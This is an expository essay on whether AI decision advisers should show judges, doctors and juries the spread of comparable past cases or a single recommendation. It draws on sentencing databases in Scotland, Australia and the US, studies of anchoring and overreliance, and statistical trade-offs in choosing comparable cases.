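# Should AI advisers show the range of precedent or give a single recommendation?

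## Two ways a machine can advise

An AI adviser is a system that informs a decision which a person then makes. A judge might consult one before passing sentence, or a doctor before choosing a treatment. Many such decisions resemble past ones, and an adviser can use those past cases in two ways. It can show the range of precedent, which is the spread of decisions or results across comparable cases (past cases similar enough to the present one to inform it). Or it can give a single recommendation, which is one answer presented as the thing to do or believe. In law, "precedent" can mean a ruling that binds later courts, but here the word has a looser sense and the past cases bind no one.

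### A burglary and eleven earlier sentences

In a hypothetical case, a judge must sentence a burglar, and eleven comparable burglaries led to prison terms of 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 12, 14, 15, 18, 24 and 36 months. One adviser shows only "12 months". Another shows all eleven terms and marks the median (12 months), the middle half (9 to 18 months) and the extremes (6 and 36 months).

The median is the middle value of an ordered list. The Queensland Sentencing Advisory Council explains that the median's advantage over the mean is that extreme values barely affect it. If the harshest of the eleven judges had imposed 60 months instead of 36, the median would still be 12, but the mean would rise from about 15 months to about 17.

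Both advisers can draw on the same eleven files, but a judge who sees only "12 months" does not learn that nine of the eleven earlier judges chose something else, or that one of them chose three times as much. It is also unclear whether "12 months" is descriptive advice, which is only information about the case (here, the middle of past practice), or prescriptive advice, which is a recommendation about what to do (here, to give this burglar 12 months).

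Sentencing information systems are databases that show judges the sentences passed in similar cases. Formally, they only describe past sentences and don't recommend one. Tata, Wilson and Hutton (1996), in *Representations of Knowledge and Discretionary Decision-Making by Decision-Support Systems*, describe one that they helped to develop for Scotland's High Court. It displays the highest and lowest past sentences but gives no guidance on how far, or in which direction, the present sentence should depart from the average. The display can still influence judges because, as they add, a judge would probably want good reasons for going outside those limits where many similar cases have been decided.

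### The forms in between

Several other forms lie between the bare figure and the full record. For the burglary they would look like this:

| Form | What the judge sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 12 months | How much earlier judges differed |
| Recommendation with the spread beside it | 12 months; past terms ran from 6 to 36, the middle half from 9 to 18 | The facts behind each term |
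| Several answers with probabilities | Under 12 months, 36%; 12 to 18 months, 45%; over 18 months, 18% (rounded) | Where the terms fall within each band |
| Range | 9 to 18 months | The four terms outside it, and any clustering inside it |
| Chart | A dot for each of the eleven terms | Why each judge chose that term |
| List of cases | Eleven entries, each with its facts and its term | The overall pattern, unless the judge works it out |

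In the burglary case, 45% is the share of past terms that fell between 12 and 18 months, not the chance that such a term is correct. In a diagnosis, however, a percentage can be the chance of being right. If the adviser is well calibrated, about 45 in every 100 patients it gives a 45% chance of having the disease do have it.

*JudgmentLens* (2026), an interface that helps people make sense of complex court judgments, is an example of the list form. For each candidate case, it gives the source, the similarities, the differences and the limitations of the comparison. It does not apply one case's outcome to another or estimate anyone's chance of success. This suits a reader preparing questions for a lawyer but is less useful to someone who only wants to know what is usual.

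*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studied the simplest form of machine advice, a bare recommendation. Participants estimated how likely it was that a person in an image was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of either "Over 21" or "Under 21", and then estimated again. In 98.1% of cases, they moved towards the recommendation or kept their original estimate. The paper lists alternatives a firm could show, including a calibrated probability, a confidence category, an explanation, and a comparison between the user's judgment and the model's record on similar cases.

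One of the few direct comparisons in medicine found no benefit from showing physicians several options rather than a single recommendation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician saw one of three displays: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians who saw the recommendation picked a top-rated treatment 56.3% of the time, against 47.9% with options to consider, 42.9% with options to avoid and 47.1% with no AI. Physicians did significantly better with the recommendation than with the options to avoid, but their results with each of the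 three displays did not differ significantly from their results without AI. One physician found it frustrating "to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and 23 of those who saw options to avoid would have preferred to see what to do.

### Past decisions and past results

The eleven prison terms are past decisions by other judges. They don't show the results of those decisions, such as whether each burglar offended again after release. An adviser can show decisions, results or both, and people use the two differently.

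In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) built several displays from one set of records. For each sepsis patient, their system found the 100 most similar patients in a hospital database. One display showed how often earlier clinicians had given each treatment, without showing their patients' outcomes. In another, the physician selected a treatment and saw the death rate among similar patients who had received it. A further display named one treatment. The researchers asked 25 physicians to think aloud while they used the displays.

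Some physicians doubted themselves when they saw what colleagues had chosen. One was inclined to stop intravenous fluids and give diuretics, drugs that remove fluid from the body, then noticed that "pretty much nobody did that" and began to look for alternatives. Another was not swayed by a consensus among earlier clinicians, believing they had felt they had to do something when waiting would have been enough. Physicians used outcome figures more often to choose between plans they were already considering. One who was weighing diuretics against doing nothing chose diuretics because outcomes were better among similar patients who had received them.

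Neither kind of record is straightforward evidence of what works. Frequencies show what doctors usually do, which may be mistaken. Death rates can also mislead, because doctors may have reserved a treatment for their sickest patients, who were more likely to die regardless of treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the 228 physicians, acknowledge that it is hard to attribute an outcome to any one decision during a long stay in intensive care.

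Treatment charts nonetheless show results, because patients and doctors choose a treatment for its effects, many of which can be counted. Patient decision aids, for example, set out treatment options and their likely results so that a patient can choose. Sentencing charts show decisions because a sentence has several purposes (proportionate punishment, deterrence, rehabilitation and public protection), and no single later event can prove it right or wrong.

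Nettle (2023), in *The Jurisprudence of the High Court of Australia on Sentencing*, describes how, in 1979, the High Court replaced a man's life sentence for manslaughter with a term of 12 years. He was paroled in 1983 and killed another man the same year. A sentencing chart would record the 12 years but not what followed. But when his second case reached the court, all the judges repeated that a sentence must not exceed what is proportionate to the crime, although they allowed danger to the community to count as one factor in setting it. On that principle, the second killing does not by itself prove that the first sentence was too short.

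### Questions of fact, usual practice and preference

The value of past cases as evidence also depends on the question. "What disease is this?" is a question of fact, with one true answer whatever anyone thinks. Past cases help answer it if someone later established the correct diagnosis, for instance by biopsy. If eight of ten patients with the same signs turned out to have a certain disease, a doctor has good reason to suspect it in the next patient, though that patient may be an exception. Diagnoses that nobody checked are evidence only of what the doctors believed.

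The question "What sentence is usual?" is about consistency with past practice, so it can be answered directly from the sentences imposed in the eleven burglaries, if they really are comparable. Whether the usual sentence is also the right one is a separate question, which the High Court of Australia has considered. According to Nettle, the court in *Hili* (2010) endorsed the view that earlier sentences are only a historical record but should still serve as a yardstick for a proposed sentence. In *Pham* (2015), it held that comparable cases illustrate the possible range of sentences without defining it.

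The distinction decided *Dalgliesh* (2017), an incest case. Victoria's Court of Appeal believed that sentences for incest across the state were too low, but it left the sentence under appeal unchanged because it fell within the usual range. The High Court of Australia's own summary, *The Director of Public Prosecutions v Charlie Dalgliesh (A Pseudonym)* (2017), reports that the judges unanimously found this to be an error, because a range so low that it reveals a mistake of principle cannot justify a sentence within it. Two of the judges added that current practice does not fix "quantitative boundaries" for later sentences, according to *DPP v Dalgliesh*, a University of Melbourne note on the case. But Australian law also requires courts to treat similar cases similarly, as the Sentencing Advisory Council's *Courts Agree on Need to Increase Sentencing for Incest* (2017) points out. It adds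 that the courts agreed on the need for higher sentences but disagreed about how to reach them.

A range can therefore be a report on past cases or an opinion about the present one. "The middle half of these eleven terms ran from 9 to 18 months" is a report, and anyone with the files can check it. An opinion would be "The judge may properly give 9 to 18 months." In *Barbaro* (2014) the High Court stopped prosecutors from proposing ranges of this second kind, partly because they depend on often unstated assumptions about which considerations matter and how much weight each deserves. If an adviser displays "9 to 18 months" without a label, the judge has to guess whether it is a report or an opinion.

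Which treatment suits a patient is a question of preference. Two patients with the same disease and the same odds can reasonably choose differently because one minds the side effects more. Both can learn from past results what tends to follow each treatment. If most earlier patients chose surgery, that shows what those patients wanted, but a new patient may want something else. Even choosing which result to display involves a preference. In the think-aloud study by Sivaraman and colleagues, one physician thought mortality was the right outcome to show, since nothing else matters if the patient dies. Another rarely thought about these patients in terms of mortality and cared more about getting them off drugs that support blood pressure.

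### Testing an adviser

Two tests apply to any of these designs: whether people who use the adviser still judge the case for themselves, and whether they notice when the adviser is wrong.

Anchoring occurs when a number seen beforehand pulls a later numerical judgment toward it. A judge who would have given the burglar 20 months but settles on 16 after seeing "12 months" has been anchored. Overreliance is accepting advice that is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that it is a behavior, not an attitude such as trust, and warn that it is harder to detect in life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments, which have no clear benchmark of correctness. For the burglary, an error would have to be something like a misread prison term or an armed robbery filed among the burglaries. A judge could spot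 either in a list of cases, but not from the recommendation "12 months" alone.

How often people agree with an adviser is weak evidence on either test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measurement methods, notes that agreement alone does not show whether people were right or how the advice influenced them. A judge who imposes a 12-month sentence after seeing a recommendation of 12 months may have copied the figure or reached it independently.

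Average accuracy is also a flawed guide, because it can hide whether people catch an adviser's errors. Suppose an adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Someone who copies every answer also gets 90 right and catches none of the ten errors. Someone who thinks about the questions and overturns six of the wrong answers, but also six of the right ones, gets 90 right too.

Real experiments show similar patterns. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate in view. The experts did better overall with the AI, but they also showed overreliance, as wrong advice led them to abandon a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7%. They also anchored on the AI's figure, which carried nearly as much weight in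 their final estimates as their own first figure did.

Advice can also change how people judge evidence without changing their average accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. The advice came from GPT-4, a model released in 2023, and was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before saying yes than people who worked without AI. Those who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as the unaided group, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw a plain recommendation. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals. Still, a lower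 threshold reduces misses at the expense of more false alarms, which in a criminal investigation means more accusations against innocent people.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that participants with access to AI advice were less willing to admit that they did not know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. Higher stakes did not significantly change the size of this effect.

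An adviser's average performance can also mislead, because it can hide poor advice in difficult cases. Sivaraman and colleagues tested their sepsis system on the records of 6,928 patients and found that its recommendations were better overall than the original clinicians' decisions. This advantage disappeared in some types of complex case, such as those where the plausible treatments varied widely. In the difficult cases then given to 228 physicians, following every recommendation would have produced a top-rated treatment 31.8% of the time, whereas physicians who saw the recommendations chose one 56.3% of the time. They did so largely by adjusting poor recommendations and choosing a similar treatment. But they also chose the exact recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians who did not see it, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation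 was poor.

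## Choosing the past cases and keeping the record sound

In the burglary example, the eleven earlier cases had already been chosen as comparable. In practice, a person or a program has to choose them, and a different choice can produce a different range.

### One case, many groups

Suppose the burglar is 19, has two earlier convictions and broke into an occupied house at night. In an invented record, most burglars under 21 got 6 to 12 months, most with two earlier convictions got 12 to 20 months, and most who broke into occupied houses at night got 14 to 24 months. All three ranges are accurate, and the burglar belongs to all three groups. Only two past cases might match on all three points. Matching on more details would eventually leave only the present burglary, which has no sentence yet.

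Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) explains that the probability of an event can change depending on how one classifies it. Many philosophers see this as a defect of theories that equate probability with frequency, but Hájek argues that rival theories, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, have their own versions of the problem. An adviser therefore does not avoid it by relabelling a frequency as a "confidence score".

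The choice of past cases can change a damages estimate by a great deal of money. *Shrinkage Estimation in the Adjudication of Civil Damage Claims* (Bavli and Chen, 2017) discusses *Jutzi-Johnson* (2001), a US appeal about an inmate who died by hanging in a jail that had failed to supervise its inmates properly. The court had to value the inmate's pain and suffering. The plaintiff cited three cases with awards of $600,000 to $1 million, but in each the suffering had lasted for hours, not minutes. The defendant looked only at other prison suicides and concluded that anything above $5,000 would be excessive. The plaintiff's lowest figure was 120 times the defendant's maximum. Judge Richard Posner rejected both groups of cases and said the parties should have looked at other deaths by asphyxiation, such as drownings, which are numerous.

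Later events can settle some of these disputes when the question is factual and comes up often. If two ways of grouping patients predict different death rates for thousands of people, the deaths that follow will show which grouping predicts worse. Later events can't test prison sentences or awards for pain in this way.

### Features, weights and a cut-off

Choosing past cases starts with deciding which features should match, and an adviser can match only on features that someone recorded. *Assessing Methodological Approaches to Sentencing Data & Analysis* (Gormley, O'Malley and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team behind Scotland's sentencing information system found official administrative data too poor for this purpose and built its own classification of cases in consultation with judges. The features should also be ones the earlier judge could have known. For example, a burglar's later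 conduct in prison cannot explain the sentence.

Each feature of a case also needs a weight. A new burglar might have a criminal record and have entered an occupied house. If one earlier burglar had the same record but entered an empty house, and another entered an occupied house but had no record, which is more similar depends on whether the record or the occupants count for more. A statistical model can estimate the weights from how much each feature added to past sentences, but they will reflect whatever influenced earlier judges, including any prejudice.

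A cut-off then limits which cases the search returns. An adviser that always takes the ten nearest cases will return ten even when none is close. One that takes every case within a set distance may return hundreds for an ordinary burglary and none for a strange one, though the judge can at least infer from the empty result that the case is unusual.

Finally, the adviser should report how many cases remain, because the lowest and highest sentences are hard to interpret without that number. If a new case comes from the same group as *n* earlier ones, the chance that its sentence falls between their lowest and highest is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), ignoring ties. That chance is 60% with four cases, so a sentence outside their range is not unusual, but the chance rises to 83% with eleven cases and 97% with 64.

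Each of these steps leaves room for discretion, which is a particular problem when one side in a dispute pays the person exercising it. In *Validating Valuation*, Baker, Gelbach and Talley (2026) study experts who value companies for courts by comparing them with similar companies. They point out that this is a form of nearest-neighbour matching, a machine-learning method that predicts an unknown value from the most similar known cases. The expert decides how many companies to include, how to measure comparability and how to combine the companies' values into one figure. The paper's 2024 version shows the effect of such choices by valuing one company, Landstar, under 24 combinations of them. After simulating valuations for 10,000 pairs of companies and dates, the three scholars concluded that even experts who use accepted methods can reach very different values.

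They propose using the data to select the comparable companies and their weights, with a form of regression that reduces the influence of weak predictors. In their simulations, the resulting estimates were accurate on average and varied much less. A judge could also ask each expert how well a model had predicted values that were not used to train it. Baker and colleagues concede that experts might then look for the model that suits them, but expect the differences to be smaller.

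That test works because a listed company has a market price to check against. A sentencing model could pass a similar test by predicting what judges usually do, but the usual sentence may be wrong, as in the *Dalgliesh* incest case. Sentencing can more easily adopt the practice of fixing the features, weights and cut-off before looking at the sentences, so that nobody can choose cases to get a particular answer.

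Gormley and colleagues report that the Scottish system let judges change the selection criteria and see how the pattern of sentences changed. A judge who saw the median rise from 12 to 17 months after dropping one criterion would learn that the criterion matters. But a judge could also keep adjusting the criteria until a preferred sentence looked normal, so it makes sense to log the searches.

### Fixed categories and similarity scores

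The simplest way to group cases is by fixed categories, such as occupied or empty house and first or repeat offence. Anyone can check which category a case belongs to, and two burglars with the same recorded facts get the same comparison. But each added feature leaves fewer cases in each category. Five yes-or-no features make 32 categories, so 1,000 burglaries would leave an average of about 31 in each. Ten features make 1,024 categories, or about one burglary in each. The boundaries are also crude. If the top category starts at £1,000, a theft of £1,010 is grouped with one of £50,000 but not with one of £990.

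A model that computes similarity scores avoids both problems. It can use all ten features at once, treat £990 and £1,010 as nearly the same, and rank every past case by its closeness to the present one. But a user cannot easily see why a case ranked highly. A model that compares the text of case files might match two burglaries because the same clerk wrote them up, and an update to the model can change the range shown for an identical burglary. Scores can also hide how unusual a case is. The sepsis system described earlier always returned 100 patients, so the count alone would not distinguish a common case from a rare one.

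The two methods work well together. Categories can require a match on what the law treats as essential, such as the offence, and scores can rank the cases that remain. The adviser can then list what matches and what differs in each case, as *JudgmentLens* does. It should also say whether each difference supports a higher or lower sentence. If a clearly more serious burglary led to 14 months, that is a reason to give less than 14 months now, but a similarity score of 0.9 does not show whether the earlier crime was more or less serious.

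### A few close cases or many looser ones

Loosening the cut-off brings in more cases, but they are less similar. For the centre of the range, measured by the mean, the trade-off has a simple formula:

**expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ number of cases**

Bias is the distance between the centre of the chosen pool and the centre of truly comparable cases. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far sentences typically lie from their average. The formula assumes that the earlier judges decided independently.

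With a standard deviation of 8 months, roughly that of the eleven burglaries, the variance is 64. Three pools then compare as follows:

| Pool | Bias | Squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 close cases | None | 0 + 64/4 = 16 | 4.0 months |
| 64 looser cases | 3 months | 9 + 64/64 = 10 | 3.2 months |
| 64 looser cases | 5 months | 25 + 64/64 = 26 | 5.1 months |

The larger pool is better when its bias is below about 3.9 months. Above that, adding more cases of the same kind won't make it better than the smaller pool, because even a million cases with a bias of 5 months would leave a squared error of 25.

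Designers can't measure the bias directly, because it depends on the same centre the adviser is trying to estimate. They can check roughly how large it is by loosening the cut-off in stages. If the average stays near 12 months as the pool grows from 4 cases to 64, the bias is probably small. If the average climbs steadily to 17 months, the added cases are probably more serious.

A loose pool distorts the spread as well as the centre. Suppose half of the 64 cases are ordinary burglaries with an average sentence of 12 months, and half are armed break-ins with an average of 22, each group with a standard deviation of 8. The pool then averages 17 months, with a standard deviation of about 9.4. A judge sentencing an ordinary burglar would see a centre five months too high and harsh sentences that belong to a different crime. An adviser that shows the range of precedent therefore needs a cleaner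 pool than one that shows only an average.

### Alignment, breadth and number

The legal scholar Hillel Bavli has developed a theory of the same trade-off for damages. US courts give juries little guidance on how much to award for pain and suffering, or as punitive damages, which punish the defendant. In *The Logic of Comparable-Case Guidance in the Determination of Awards*, Bavli (2017) argues that courts should tell juries what earlier juries awarded in comparable cases, without binding them to those amounts.

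*The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering* (Bavli and Mozer, 2019) summarises three factors that Bavli asks courts to balance when choosing past cases. They are how closely the facts of those cases match the present one (alignment), how varied the cases are (breadth), and how many there are. In *Jutzi-Johnson*, the plaintiff's cases were badly aligned, because the suffering in them lasted far longer, and the defendant's were too narrow. The court could pick the final set from cases that it and the two sides had proposed. It could also give jurors a summary of each case's facts so that they could judge how comparable it was.

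Bavli and Chen turned this into mathematics. In their model, a juror combines a personal view of the right award with the average of the past awards, and gives each a weight inversely proportional to its variance. Past awards that lie close together therefore pull hard on the juror, while scattered ones pull gently. If the present case has a single correct award, the guidance reduces the expected squared error whenever

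**misalignment² < 2 × variance of past awards + variance of unguided awards**

where misalignment is the gap between the average past award and the correct one.

In one of Bavli and Chen's examples, the correct award is $2 million and unguided awards have a standard deviation of $2 million. The past awards average $4.2 million. If they are tightly bunched, with a standard deviation of $200,000, the juror gives them about 99% of the weight, and the squared error rises by 18.6%. If their standard deviation is $1.5 million, the juror gives them 64% of the weight, and the squared error falls by 37.5%. Bavli and Chen conclude that guidance usually helps, and that it does serious harm only when the past awards are both far from the correct award and close together.

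This protection works only if jurors can see the spread. An adviser that displayed only "$4.2 million" would give them no reason to be more cautious in one case than in the other. Jurors must also use the spread roughly as a statistician would. Bavli and Chen assumed they would, and Bavli and Mozer later reported some experimental support for that assumption.

Bavli and Chen say that 5 to 15 cases are often enough to estimate the average and the spread. That may be too few for an adviser whose main purpose is to show the spread. Even with bell-shaped data, a standard deviation calculated from five cases is typically off by about a third, and one from 15 cases by about a fifth. Damages usually include a few enormous awards, which make the estimate even less reliable.

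### Whether past awards carry old errors forward

Some legal scholars object to learning from past awards. Geistfeld (1995), in *Placing a Price on Pain and Suffering*, asks why courts should base future awards on earlier ones if the earlier ones were arbitrary. Similar cases might then get similar awards that are all wrong. Geistfeld preferred to calculate awards by a separate method. In 1991, Peter Schuck made a related complaint about a plan to base fixed schedules of damages on earlier awards, saying it would "impound and then compound" past distortions.

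Bavli replies that much of the arbitrariness is random and partly cancels out across cases. The earlier cases may introduce some bias because they are not identical to the present one, but this bias is normally small compared with the reduction in scatter. Bavli and Mozer illustrate this with a case where the correct award is $100,000. Juries that award $90,000, $93,000, $97,000 and $100,000 are slightly too low on average, with a typical error of about $6,000. Juries that award nothing, $50,000, $150,000 and $200,000 are exactly right on average, but their typical error is about $79,000, so a plaintiff would be much safer with the first group.

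This is a good answer to the complaint about random variation, but not to the complaint about shared error. If juries everywhere undervalue a certain kind of injury, the average of their verdicts will undervalue it too, whether it covers 15 verdicts or 1,500. Bavli and Mozer cannot detect this error, because they define the correct award as the average that many unguided juries would reach. They adopt this definition for convenience and accept that real awards are probably biased to some degree. The low incest sentences in *Dalgliesh* were a shared error of this sort. Because they looked consistent on the record alone, it took an argument about the gravity of the crime to expose the error.

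*Analogical Reasoning*, a textbook chapter on legal argument, accepts that treating like cases alike can repeat an injustice. But it notes that cases are rarely alike in every respect, so a thoughtful lawyer can argue that an unjust precedent does not apply. The lawyer needs a list of cases with their facts to make that argument.

### When advice enters the record

So far, the earlier decisions have come from people who had not seen the adviser. Once judges start to use it, the sentences they give with its advice become past cases for later judges.

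Suppose judges' sentences would have a standard deviation of 8 months without advice, and each judge moves 30% of the way towards a displayed median of 12 months. A judge inclined to give 20 months gives 17.6, and one inclined to give 6 gives 7.8. Every gap between judges shrinks to 70% of its size, so the standard deviation in the record is 5.6 months rather than the true 8.

If later judges form their views from the facts, the law and their own experience, those views still differ by 8 months and the recorded spread stays at 5.6. But if they learn what is normal from the record, their views differ by only 5.6 months before they consult the adviser. The display then narrows the differences again, and the recorded spread falls to about 3.9 months. Another round would reduce it to 2.7.

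The narrower record also looks more trustworthy. Under Bavli and Chen's weighting rule, someone whose own judgments vary by 8 months should give the record 50% of the weight when its spread is 8 months, 67% when it is 5.6 and 81% when it is 3.9. The record would gain influence without adding any evidence about the right sentence.

Mistakes can become permanent in the same way. Suppose misfiled cases make the displayed median five months too high, and judges move 30% of the way towards it. Their sentences are then 1.5 months too high on average. If the next judges have independent views, the error falls to less than half a month once the new sentences have replaced the old ones. If they take their views from the record, they start 1.5 months too high, see a median that is also 1.5 months too high, and stay there.

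Economists have studied an extreme version of this, called an information cascade, since the early 1990s. Suppose doctors diagnose the same patient in turn, and each would be right 70% of the time alone. Each can see the earlier diagnoses but not the evidence behind them. If the first two agree, a third doctor who privately disagrees does best to follow them, because two opinions outweigh one. Every later doctor is in the same position and does the same. The first two have a 9% chance of both being wrong, in which case a hundred matching diagnoses would contain only two independent opinions. This can happen without any doctor being anchored or careless, because the record contains their conclusions without the private judgments behind them.

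Computer scientists have a related term, performative prediction, for forecasts that change what they forecast. Some help bring about the outcome they predict, as when the sentence shown to judges becomes the one they usually impose. Others help prevent it. If a hospital sends nurses to visit patients with a high predicted risk of readmission, and the visits work, fewer of those patients return. A model trained on the new record might then rate them as low-risk, and the hospital might stop the visits that kept them well. In either case, a model can fit the record well because it helped produce that record.

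Courts had a version of this problem before AI. Baker and colleagues note that a judge without expertise in finance will often adopt one side's reasoning about how to value a company. Once that reasoning is in a written ruling, later experts can cite it to justify the same choice, and companies may arrange their deals with it in mind.

### Keeping some judgments independent

The most direct remedy is to record first judgments. The judge enters a provisional sentence before the adviser displays anything, and the system stores it with the final sentence. Future ranges then use the provisional sentences. This would also break a cascade among doctors, since later doctors could see what each earlier one had thought independently. But recording first judgments takes time, and busy people may enter the first number that comes to mind. England and Wales ended a survey of Crown Court sentencing in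 2015 partly because judges found it onerous, according to Gormley and colleagues.

Marking advised cases takes less work. Each entry would state whether the judge consulted the adviser, what it displayed and which version was running. Analysts could then leave advised cases out of the range or examine them separately. They should be careful about comparing advised sentences with unadvised ones, though, because judges may consult the adviser mostly in difficult cases, where sentences would vary more anyway.

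Withholding advice in a random sample of cases solves that problem. If a court system handles 2,000 burglaries a year and withholds advice in 10% of them, the 200 sentences are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within roughly 5%, again assuming bell-shaped data. A widening gap between the two groups' spreads would show how much the adviser was pulling sentences together. Some defendants would miss out on whatever benefit the adviser brings, so the share of cases without advice should be no larger than the measurement requires.

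Even these safeguards weaken with time, because judges remember what the adviser showed them in other cases. In the example where the recorded spread fell to 3.9 months, the spread in the judges' first judgments and in the sentences they passed without advice would already have narrowed to 5.6 months. Measuring the original spread of 8 months would require judges who had never used the adviser or learned from its record, or an archive from before its launch. The archive is easier to keep, but it becomes less relevant as laws and crimes change.

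## What courts learned from showing judges past sentences

Courts first built sentencing information systems in the 1980s, once computers could search thousands of past sentences quickly. *Exploring Unwarranted Disparities in Sentencing in Scotland* (Tata, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1953 proposal to give judges information about each other's sentences, so that they could compare their own sentencing with their colleagues'. Databases followed in British Columbia, other Canadian provinces and New South Wales. Scotland's High Court, which tries the country's most serious crimes, began work on its own system in 1993.

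### How the Scottish system worked

The Scottish project started when Lord Ross, then the country's second most senior judge, saw the New South Wales system at a conference in Canada and approached the law school at the University of Strathclyde. According to the 1996 article by Tata and colleagues, a government-funded feasibility study ran until January 1995, and the next phase aimed to introduce the system to up to 13 judges. Ministers were proposing guidelines and mandatory minimum sentences, and senior judges hoped to prevent these by pursuing consistency themselves.

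A judge could search in two ways. Suppose a man breaks into a house, ties up the owner and drives off in the owner's car. The judge could search by the most serious conviction, perhaps robbery, and add details such as the other convictions. This works badly when two or three convictions are equally serious. The judge could also search for similar episodes as a whole. The researchers added this second option because judges said they often thought of such a case as one course of conduct, not a list of charges.

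The screen showed how often the court had imposed each penalty in the matching cases. The database also held appeal decisions and sentencing judges' short notes on anything important that the categories had missed. It eventually covered all the sentences the High Court passed between 1989 and 2003, about 15,000 cases.

Gormley and colleagues say the system was meant to let judges who already had a sentence in mind check whether it was broadly in line with the usual range. In the burglary example, a judge inclined to give 20 months would see the median of 12 and could ask what made this burglary worse than most. But consulting the system was voluntary, and a judge could just as easily look at the chart before forming a view.

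### Why it lapsed

By the early 2000s the threat of guidelines had receded and different people held the senior judicial posts, so the system lost much of its support. The university handed it over to the courts service, whose clerks were supposed to enter new cases. Tata and colleagues reported in 2026 that senior managers chose not to provide the recommended training and quality checks. A senior clerk maintained that the clerks were professionals and would know what to do. Over time the clerks felt less obliged to enter cases, and judges lost interest in the database.

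Tata and colleagues had already warned in their 1996 article that the system might have no government body with a direct interest in defending it from criticism and budget pressure. They also expected that it would be hard to fund changes that judges requested.

Cyrus Tata helped build the system and co-wrote the 1996 article and both later reports, so this is largely the developers' account, and the courts service might give a different one. Still, the history of similar systems elsewhere broadly fits the developers' explanation.

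### Systems in other countries

| System | What it held | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Doob and Park, four Canadian provinces | Past sentences; in Saskatchewan, eventually only appeal court information | Six years; only Saskatchewan's was still running by 1990 |
| Hogarth, British Columbia | Past sentences, matched on a few characteristics | 1987 to 1992 |
| New South Wales | Penalty statistics, sentencing law and appeal judgments | Development began in 1988; still running |
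| Scotland | About 15,000 High Court cases, with judges' notes | Developed from 1993; lapsed in the 2000s |
| Ireland | Statistics, individual cases and summaries of judgments | Public website launched in 2010 |

Anthony Doob, who designed the first of these systems with Norman Park, gave two main reasons why Canadian judges made little use of it. The judges had little interest in what other trial judges were currently doing, because current practice carried no weight in their legal tradition. They took their guidance from the appeal courts, and the database had no comparable authority.

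John Hogarth's system in British Columbia had other problems. Its IT director told the Scottish researchers that judges had too little say in the design and found the information unhelpful. Collecting the data and running a powerful mainframe computer were also very expensive. Uri Schild, who was developing his own sentencing adviser, thought the system described each case by too few characteristics and quickly ran out of matches because it did not rank those characteristics by importance. Without a ranking, users whose search finds nothing have no guide to which characteristic to drop first.

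New South Wales has kept its system going longer than any other jurisdiction. A permanent body, the Judicial Commission, runs it as part of a wider research service for judges. When the Scottish researchers described the commission in 1996, the state's Chief Justice chaired it and it also trained judges. This supports the view that a system needs to be based in a judicial institution. But the New South Wales database also put appeal judgments beside the statistics, which may have mattered just as much to judges who cared about legal authority.

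A committee of Irish judges surveyed systems abroad, found Scotland's the most relevant and took advice from Tata, according to the University of Strathclyde's *Influence on judicial decision making and increased public understanding of sentencing practice*. The judges put their own system on a public website and had trained people record the cases. But it held only a little over 1,000 cases at its launch, when Irish courts dealt with around 500,000 criminal matters a year. In 2022 an Irish judicial committee was still commissioning advice on how to collect sentencing data, which led to the report by Gormley and colleagues.

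Scotland can now show judges less about past sentences than it could 20 years ago. The 2026 report by Tata and colleagues concludes that official data cannot be used to compare like cases, because researchers cannot properly account for the seriousness of the crime, earlier convictions and the plea all at once. A commission's report on the Scottish Government website describes delays across the justice system caused by poor data sharing and manual handling. Scotland's Sentencing Council, created in 2015, could maintain a new database. Tata and colleagues suggest either a full survey of sentences or a series of smaller ones on particular topics.

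The Crown Court survey in England and Wales was meant to cover every case, but in its last year judges returned forms for only 60% of them, although some courts returned more than 90%. If harsher judges were more likely to skip the form, a chart built from the returned forms would make sentences look more lenient than they were.

### What the American averages leave out

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Judiciary Sentencing Information* platform, or JSIN, provides figures on federal sentences to judges and the public. Federal guidelines already give the judge a suggested range, based on a score for the offence and a category for the criminal record. JSIN adds the average and median sentences that other judges imposed over the latest five full fiscal years in cases with the same main guideline, final offence score and criminal record category.

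Defence lawyers criticised the platform soon after its launch in 2021 because its averages and medians covered only people who went to prison, leaving out those who received only probation, a fine or home confinement. In the burglary example, suppose four more burglars had received probation. Counting each as zero months of prison lowers the median from 12 months to 10 and the mean from about 15 to about 11. The higher figures accurately describe the prison terms, but they are misleading for a judge who is still deciding whether to send the burglar to prison.

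JSIN also leaves out most cases in which prosecutors asked for a lower sentence because the defendant had helped them. That makes sense if the present defendant has not helped prosecutors. But the critics pointed out that the averages included sentences set by mandatory minimums, which judges could not go below. Those sentences are weak evidence of what judges thought the crime deserved. Leaving out many low sentences while keeping high ones required by law raises the average, even if there is a reason for each choice.

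The platform gives no figures when fewer than three matching people went to prison, but three is still a very small sample. If sentences have a standard deviation of 8 months, as in the burglary example, the average of three will typically differ from the true average by about 4.6 months.

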